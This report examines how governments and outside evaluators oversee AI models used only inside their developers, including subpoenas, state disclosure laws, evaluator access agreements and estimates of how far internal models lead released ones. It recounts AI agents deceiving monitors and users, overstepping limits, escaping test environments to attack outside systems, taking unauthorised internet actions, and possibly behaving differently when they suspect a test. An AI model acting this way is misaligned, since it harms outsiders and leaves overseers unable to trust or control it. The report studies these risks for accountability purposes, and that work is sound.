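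The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used its existing powers to investigate AI companies. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

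The FTC can subpoena records that a company would never volunteer, so it can learn much more than a quarterly summary would reveal. But the agency looks for unfair or deceptive practices, and deception requires a misleading claim. If a developer says nothing in public about its internal models, the agency has less evidence to examine. State laws may unintentionally help, because they require large developers to publish statements about how they manage internal use, and a regulator can compare those statements with what the company did.

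### One model from January to December

Suppose a large frontier developer with offices in San Francisco and New York finishes training a model in January 2027. Staff in both cities use it all year, and in December the company retires it without releasing it. Both states' laws are in force, and the company keeps to the three-month schedule.

| What happens | What California receives | What New York receives | What the public sees |
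|---|---|---|---|
| January: training ends | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model; the company's disclosure statement is already on file | The company's general framework and its name on New York's list |
| February: most staff start using the model | Nothing, though the company must review its risk assessments | The same | Nothing |
| End of March, June, September and December | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Nothing |
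| 10 June: the company discovers that the model has deceived its monitors, and decides this materially raises catastrophic risk | An incident report by 25 June | An incident report by 13 June | Nothing yet |
| September: a thief copies the weights, and nobody gets hurt | No incident report | No incident report | Nothing, unless somebody talks |
| December: the company retires the model | No transparency report | No transparency report | Nothing |
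| January 2028: the states' annual reports | – | – | Anonymous, combined information about incidents |

If Congress had passed the federal bill, officials who knew about the model could have asked for its weights at any time during the year, but the ban on deployment would never have applied.

The states are better informed than they appear from outside. By the end of March each could have a summary of the risks of the company's internal use, and in June each would learn of a serious warning sign within days or weeks. Neither law expressly requires the summary to name the model, describe its abilities, or give its training compute or number of users. A short statement that the company had assessed its internal models and found the risk acceptable might satisfy the wording, but nobody would know until the attorney general sued and a court ruled.

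The company's duty to report in June also depends on its own decision about risk. If it concludes that the deception was minor, the fourth row of the table no longer applies, and the public record for the year consists of a framework and a name on a list. If the same events had happened in 2026, the New York column would have been empty as well.

### What California has received, and what it has done

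Large developers on a three-month schedule should have sent California three rounds of summaries by the end of September 2026, with a fourth due around the end of the year. No public account of their contents seems to exist, so outsiders cannot tell how long the summaries are or whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the warning signs of May and June.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, lists basic questions that California had yet to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report supports SB 53's approach of trusting companies to manage risks while the government verifies their claims, but it says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

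The most specific public accusation under SB 53 concerns a release. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, that it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could tell that the assessments had not been published because OpenAI had publicly committed to publishing them. If OpenAI had used Astra only internally, any risk assessments would have gone to the state as confidential summaries, and the Midas Project could not have known whether one was missing.

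California has acted against OpenAI over its internal models, but mainly through older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta first subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). He then announced a lawsuit on 15 November in his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, which could still include SB 53.

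The complaint is almost entirely about OpenAI's internal conduct. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that such tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says talk of rogue AI distracts from the company's decisions. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

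If the state wins, companies could be liable for what an unreleased model does to outsiders, regardless of how SB 53 defines its terms. That would give them a strong reason to contain their models. But it would not give the state information about a model that had so far harmed nobody, because nuisance and deception cases usually begin after something has gone wrong, as this one did.

The fines in SB 53 are too small to have the same effect. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's limit for the same company would be about 600 times as high.

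In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would have the state set the standards, widen incident reporting and require independent testing during training and development as well as after release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom has also signed two laws to increase the supply of outside checkers. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors. Until the legislature makes such checks compulsory, California will learn about internal models only from the companies, their employees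 or the people they harm.

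## What outside evaluators are shown

No American law requires companies to let outsiders examine their internal models, but several have agreed to it. The most ambitious examination so far ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, when METR studied the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission.

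### Four companies and one public report

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. Evaluators can sometimes find plans to cheat in this text, or speculation that the task is a test. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four companies.

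METR had argued a year earlier that tests just before release come too late for powerful AI. This exercise avoided that problem by assessing companies instead of product launches, so it could cover models that their developers never meant to sell. But a model that a company finished in April would not have been reviewed until the next round, however much the company used it in the meantime.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To judge the agents' means, it used benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

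METR drew its evidence on the agents' motives from public documents, its own tests and incidents that the companies reported privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power.

The models' opportunity to cause harm depended on the companies' monitoring, which caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its defences, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). The researcher found weaknesses, but METR thought they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

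METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running while the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The attack on Hugging Face four months later fits that conclusion fairly well, since OpenAI took more than a week to connect the attack to its own agents. The delay is weaker evidence about whether agents could withstand an active investigation, because OpenAI was not conducting one for most of that time.

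### What the companies could hold back

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. This gave METR more independence than some earlier arrangements, which required it to submit its evaluation reports to the developer for approval. But any company could leave the exercise silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company could read a damning private report and withdraw without the public ever knowing that it had taken part, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and left.

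Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR is unusually frank that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR rarely contested redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that the main one is wrong. But a regulator would probably most like to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, and the terms made that hard to publish.

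METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but it is unclear whether it has happened. The assessments METR published in October and November each cover only Anthropic.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company can also write its own assessment and ask an outsider to check it. On 14 August Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to sell. Some of the disclosures were embarrassing, such as the unfiltered chats in the article's title.

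Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the "low" rating largely on three claims. The first is that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the skills needed to do harm without getting caught. The second is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. The third is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

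Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less faith in the alignment training and safeguards. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

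This makes the agreement much less reassuring. If a model is safe because it is weak, its successor may not be safe, and a company that cannot reliably detect a rise in risk may not know when this reason for reassurance no longer applies.

METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the public version was true.

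Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. METR worked only from Anthropic's written report, so it could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion but could not look for evidence that Anthropic had missed.

Earlier in the year, METR had also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received an unredacted version in February and a revised one in March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. Outside review can evidently involve back-and-forth between the evaluator and the company, which helps the company correct mistakes but makes it harder for the public to see what the first draft got wrong.

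### Evaluators with a desk in the building

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff got workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

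Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers do. Anthropic's first search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems relied on an AI agent and missed a set of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these records, which contained a fourth intrusion, in August while assembling material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

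Outside evaluators may be shown evidence that the public never sees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered.

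One private detail that became public shows how access can tell evaluators more than a company's published report. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number, but few readers would have guessed how close it was to two.

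Brinsa also notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models for this assessment. METR had been able to use the models in the spring, while in the autumn it had more records and more time with staff. An evaluator would ideally have both kinds of access, because records show what a model did at work and direct access lets the evaluator try things the company did not think of.

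OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they do not depend on a release. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether strong tests provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

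Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Conversations with employees come under a stricter rule. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could check the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The stricter rule is a sensible protection against gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over its employees' testimony.

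Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI instead provides some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. An evaluator with an employee's access might notice a problem that nobody had thought to include in the assessment.

### Whether a guest can be a watchdog

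The sharpest criticism of these arrangements is *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that METR is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Most importantly, Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

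The objection about power seems right, because Anthropic could stop inviting METR if METR became too troublesome. METR's account of the spring exercise shows that an evaluator can feel this pressure without anyone making a threat. But Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement as a fig leaf. A month after that essay, METR published a review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, saying that Anthropic's case against misalignment was far from adequate.

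Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. She wants evaluators to concentrate on producing new evidence and to publish as much of it as they can, so that outsiders can reach their own conclusions and spot evaluators who are too friendly to companies. Six weeks later, METR's November assessment fell well short of this standard because of Anthropic's redactions.

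A company's promises may also give an evaluator little to check. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, including that the company's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. That may be so, but without binding provisions on internal deployment, evaluators have no commitment to audit the company against.

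### Government testers

Governments could in principle require access to models by law, but so far most have depended on developers' permission, as other outside evaluators do. Britain set up the AI Security Institute without a legal power to demand models, so the institute has relied on developers' cooperation. It tests leading systems before and after deployment and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, according to a UK government factsheet. That description leaves unclear whether the institute would get access to a model that will never be deployed to customers.

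The institute can publish unfavourable findings. On 4 August it published a report on the hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute normally gave models internet access in such tests at the time, so the report was embarrassing for the institute too. But Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to outside customers, so the case does not show what the institute could publish about a model whose existence the developer wanted to keep secret.

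The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They date from 5 May 2026 and provide for tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets officials see what a model can really do. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported.

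The American agreements also cover research, which might let officials study an internal-only model. It is unclear whether any developer has to offer such a model, or what CAISI may publish about it. Because CAISI focuses on national security, the most worrying results would probably stay confidential.

In spring 2026, companies largely decided which of their models European officials could examine. The EU's AI Office could not use Claude Mythos Preview, despite weeks of requests from European authorities, whereas OpenAI gave those authorities access to one of its cyber models.

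Since August, the AI Office has had the power to insist on evaluating models. It is the only one of the three bodies with this power, but the power applies only to models that the Act covers, and lawyers still disagree about whether that includes models used only inside the company. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so they could use an evaluation to inform a decision without the public seeing it.

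| Evaluator | Is access voluntary? | Does it reach models not meant for release? | What may the evaluator publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Yes | Yes, if one was the company's most capable | Its conclusions, but companies controlled their own secrets |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Yes | Yes, through records and scores | Its conclusions, after redaction of much of the evidence |
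| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes | Yes, for selected unreleased models | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Unclear | Has published unfavourable findings about a model in restricted release |
| CAISI | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | No, if the Act covers the model | Disputed | Limited by its duty to protect trade secrets |

### When a model suspects a test

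An evaluator with full access to a model can still reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently under test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model would act against its developers' intentions.

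Suppose a model would misbehave in one out of ten tasks it believed were real, and never when it suspected a test. If it suspected a test in 96% of evaluations, the chance of catching it in any one evaluation would be 4% of 10%, or 0.4%. The chance that 100 evaluations would all look clean is 0.996^100, or about 67%, so evaluators would probably give a clean report to a model that misbehaved in a tenth of its real work.

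The institute's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 is like this. A model can suspect that it is in a test and then decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, as it seems to have done in Anthropic's four intrusions, where the models were too ready to believe their targets were simulated. A test can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as hide one, and an evaluator may not know which has happened.

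Evaluators knew before December that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. In its spring exercise, METR put little weight on benchmarks meant to measure how likely a model is to misbehave, and relied more on incidents and on the incentives that training creates.

By reading a model's chain of thought, evaluators can find out that it suspects a test. METR found in the spring that the companies' best models could not carry out long reasoning without writing it down, which was encouraging. But if the employees who spoke to Mills in November are right about hidden and false reasoning, the chain of thought is weaker evidence about the newest internal models than about the ones METR saw.

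UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Audits suffer most when models can recognise that they are being tested. A model fixing one software bug after another has less reason to suspect a test, so records of ordinary work may reveal more than another set of test questions. The developer keeps those records on its own servers. METR's staff at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI may get to read some of them, but a government tester who receives only a copy of the model will not.

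## How far unreleased models are ahead, and whether forecasters can tell

Developers' own records would also show how far their unreleased models are ahead of the ones they sell. Outsiders have no regular measurement of this gap, and people who follow the industry disagree widely about its size. Some think competition keeps it to a few weeks, because a company that withholds a better model loses customers to rivals that release theirs. Others think it is large or growing. The employees who spoke to Mills in November called the unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale.

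People disagree about the size of the gap partly because some measure it in months and others in capability. A gap of a few months can still be large in capability if models are improving fast enough.

### Seventeen changes of lead

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led this index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks. At that rate, a company that held back its best model for six months could expect the public lead to change three or four times in that time.

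This is the best evidence for a short gap, but Epoch AI does not conclude that the gap is short. In its work on open-weight models, it acknowledges that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

The record of lead changes also compares only released models. If every company had delayed every model by six months, the same 17 changes would have happened in the same order, six months later. Competition pushes a company to sell a model better than its rivals' products, but that may not be the best model it has.

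### How long companies have waited

Release lags are better evidence, though few companies publish the dates needed to calculate them. GPT-4's six-month lag comes from its system card, as Pistillo notes, and the date when Anthropic gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview comes from that model's system card. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Epoch AI lists a publication date almost four months before the release date. The other dates in the table come from the companies' announcements and from accounts of the summer's incidents.

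| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | First outside access | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About six months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 at the latest | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 at the latest | None | Never released |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, partners only | 42 days |
| OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face attack | 8 July 2026 at the latest | None | Never meant for release |
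| GPT-6 Astra | July 2026 at the latest | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | At least 34 days |

The only exact lag from 2026 is much shorter than GPT-4's, which is consistent with the competition view. However, that lag ends at restricted release, and the general public waited 105 days from 24 February for a comparable model, Claude Fable 5. The starting date is also slightly imprecise. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, so "first internal use" can mean use of a model that is still changing.

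Averaging these lags gives too low a figure, because a model that is never released has no lag to include. Two of the six models in the table were never released, and there may be others that outsiders haven't heard of.

Releasing one model does not close the gap between released and unreleased models. Only a few days after selected customers got access to Astra, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, which was produced by a stronger unreleased model.

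### What a lag is worth

Converting a lead in months into a lead in capability requires a measure of capability that grows at a known rate. The usual measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a set of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the expert's time. The model's 50% time horizon is the expert time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

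If the horizon doubles every D months and the lag is L months, the internal model is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). A six-month lag gives a factor of about 1.8 (2^(6/7)) if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 2.8 (2^(6/4)) if it doubles every four.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR's estimates of it are shorter for more recent periods. In January, METR (2026) put it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

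| Release lag | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Mythos Preview to partners) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Three and a half months (to Fable 5) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Six months (GPT-4) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The right-hand column is the closest to the recent pace. At the pace in that column, a company that waited as long to release a model as OpenAI did with GPT-4 would have an internal model with four times the horizon of the one it was selling. If customers had a model that could handle five-hour tasks, staff would have one that could handle 20-hour tasks. With a lag like that of Mythos Preview, the staff's model would handle seven-hour tasks.

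However, multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor does not always represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes, within that range, so a factor of 1.8 or 2.8 would have meant little then. The horizons of 2026 models are far above 30 minutes, where each doubling should represent about the same increase in difficulty. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may also have come from models crossing the range where difficulty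 hardly rises. If so, a three-month doubling time is too short for today's models.

Some errors in the horizons have little effect on this arithmetic. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the error cancels out when one model's horizon is divided by another's.

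Measuring the gap directly would be harder than calculating it. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than 12-fold range. If METR tested an internal model with a true horizon 1.4 times as long, it probably could not tell the two models apart on these tasks. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as fewer tasks remained that models could not do. Fixing one statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

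### Forecasting from models that are already old

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a trend through released models. If the release lag is constant, that trend still has the correct slope. Suppose the best internal model's capability after t months is 2^(t/D). The best released model is what the company had L months earlier, so its capability is 2^((t−L)/D), which is the internal figure divided by the constant 2^(L/D). Both figures double every D months, so a forecaster who sees only released models will estimate the growth rate correctly but underestimate the capability of the best internal model.

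A lengthening lag, by contrast, makes progress look slower to outsiders than it is. If internal models double every D months and the lag grows by r months every month, released models appear to double every D/(1−r) months. For example, if a company's internal models double every four months and its lag grows from two months to six over a year, r is one third and the public trend shows a doubling every six months. This may be the most worrying possibility for a regulator, because a company that was keeping more to itself would appear to be slowing down.

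Shrinking lags have the opposite effect. If lags fell from GPT-4's six months to six weeks over the three years to April 2026, then r was about −1/8, and the public trend has been about an eighth faster than the true pace. A measured doubling time of 131 days would mean about 147 days inside the companies. This difference is too small to explain the acceleration METR reports.

Measurement adds a second delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for public models only, and METR asks readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable ones. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and the number is solid. Going by its log of updates and Epoch AI's release dates, estimates came 15 days after release for Claude Opus 4.6, 36 days for GPT-5.4 and 55 days for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The delay for Gemini 3.1 Pro was longer than the time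 Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic before partners got access. By May, METR was also warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how unreleased models can lead a careful forecaster astray. On 14 January she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The longest measured at that point was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at 12 hours, and by March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). An early version of Opus 4.6 was already running inside Anthropic in January, when it broke into other organisations' systems during a test.

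If she had known what that model could do and applied the same growth rate from 12 hours, she would have forecast about 43 hours for the end of the year, above her own 80th percentile. She says the 12-hour figure is noisy, so this is weak evidence. But her forecast for the end of December was out of date by early February, at least partly because of a model that already existed when she made the forecast.

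Claims about open-weight models have the same limitation. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient toward the open models, and the gap grows to six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

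All of these figures compare open models with closed models that have a public score. Comparing open models with the best models that exist, including unreleased ones, requires adding the release lag. If open models are four months behind released models, and released models are three and a half months behind internal ones, open models are seven and a half months behind the best that exist. Epoch AI's data include one system marked as unreleased, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician from May 2026, but give no score for it.

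### When progress speeds up inside

The arithmetic so far is based on a steady pace of progress. If the pace increases, the same release lag produces a larger gap in capability. A three-month lag gives a factor of 1.7 when the doubling time is four months, and 2.8 when it is two months.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's inside assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that recent progress was twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. If growth in time horizons sped up in the same proportion, their doubling time would fall from three months to six weeks, and they would increase about fivefold over the 105 days between Mythos Preview's opening to staff and Fable 5's release.

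The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, took METR's assessment very seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that it implied a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. (METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and 2^0.8 is about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The group kept the model but threw out the simulated futures that did not fit METR's estimate. In those that remained, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was now February 2027.

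They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Afterwards, every author expected it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

This is probably the clearest sign that forecasters cannot tell from outside how far ahead unreleased models are. Professional AI forecasters gave a chance of less than one in 25 to something that METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal evidence, thought was probably already happening. The evidence isn't conclusive, because METR's range begins at 1.3 times, which would have been a much milder surprise. Lifland and colleagues also suspect faults in their own model, which better access would not have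 fixed. And because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, reached a similar view by comparing METR's report with Anthropic's filing for its share sale. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of METR's report.

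In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay reads the same evidence less dramatically, using a redrawn version of the one chart of internal scores that METR was able to publish. Two unreleased Anthropic models on the chart have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the current trend of 29 points a year. The user thinks the data fit a single large jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. This is one anonymous person's reading of a chart with most of its context missing, but it is one of the few public comparisons of released and unreleased models on the same scale. The gap could be different for any models that Anthropic left off the chart.

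Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the measure itself. OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their AI can complete in real work inside the company. He finds that, at 80% reliability, forecasts built from public benchmarks predict tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI reports and 41 times as long as Google reports. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

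METR would expect some of this, because its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it warns that real work is messier. The comparison also doesn't change the gap between internal and released models. Customers' real work is messy too, and if both models do 33 times worse outside the benchmark, the ratio between them stays the same. The slow growth since June is harder to dismiss. If AI were rapidly pulling ahead inside these companies, their internal data should show it, and Naam's figures show less of it than the forecasters expected. But his evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, and METR's comes from Anthropic, so both could be right.

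*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update on the abilities most relevant to AI research, covers only public models. According to its full title, these abilities are also getting harder to measure. If progress speeds up inside a company, this should eventually show in the models it releases. But outsiders have to wait for a release, then for the model to be measured, and then for enough further models to tell a steeper trend from one unusually good result.

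### More computing power for each task

So far the internal model has been ahead because it is newer, but it can also be ahead because the company runs it differently. Charnock and colleagues, citing 2025 work by the philosopher Toby Ord, say that the computing power used while a model is running, known as inference compute, can raise its performance far beyond what its training alone would suggest. A developer can use much more of it on its own tasks than it includes in the product it sells, so staff could get more out of a model than customers even if both had the same one on the same day.

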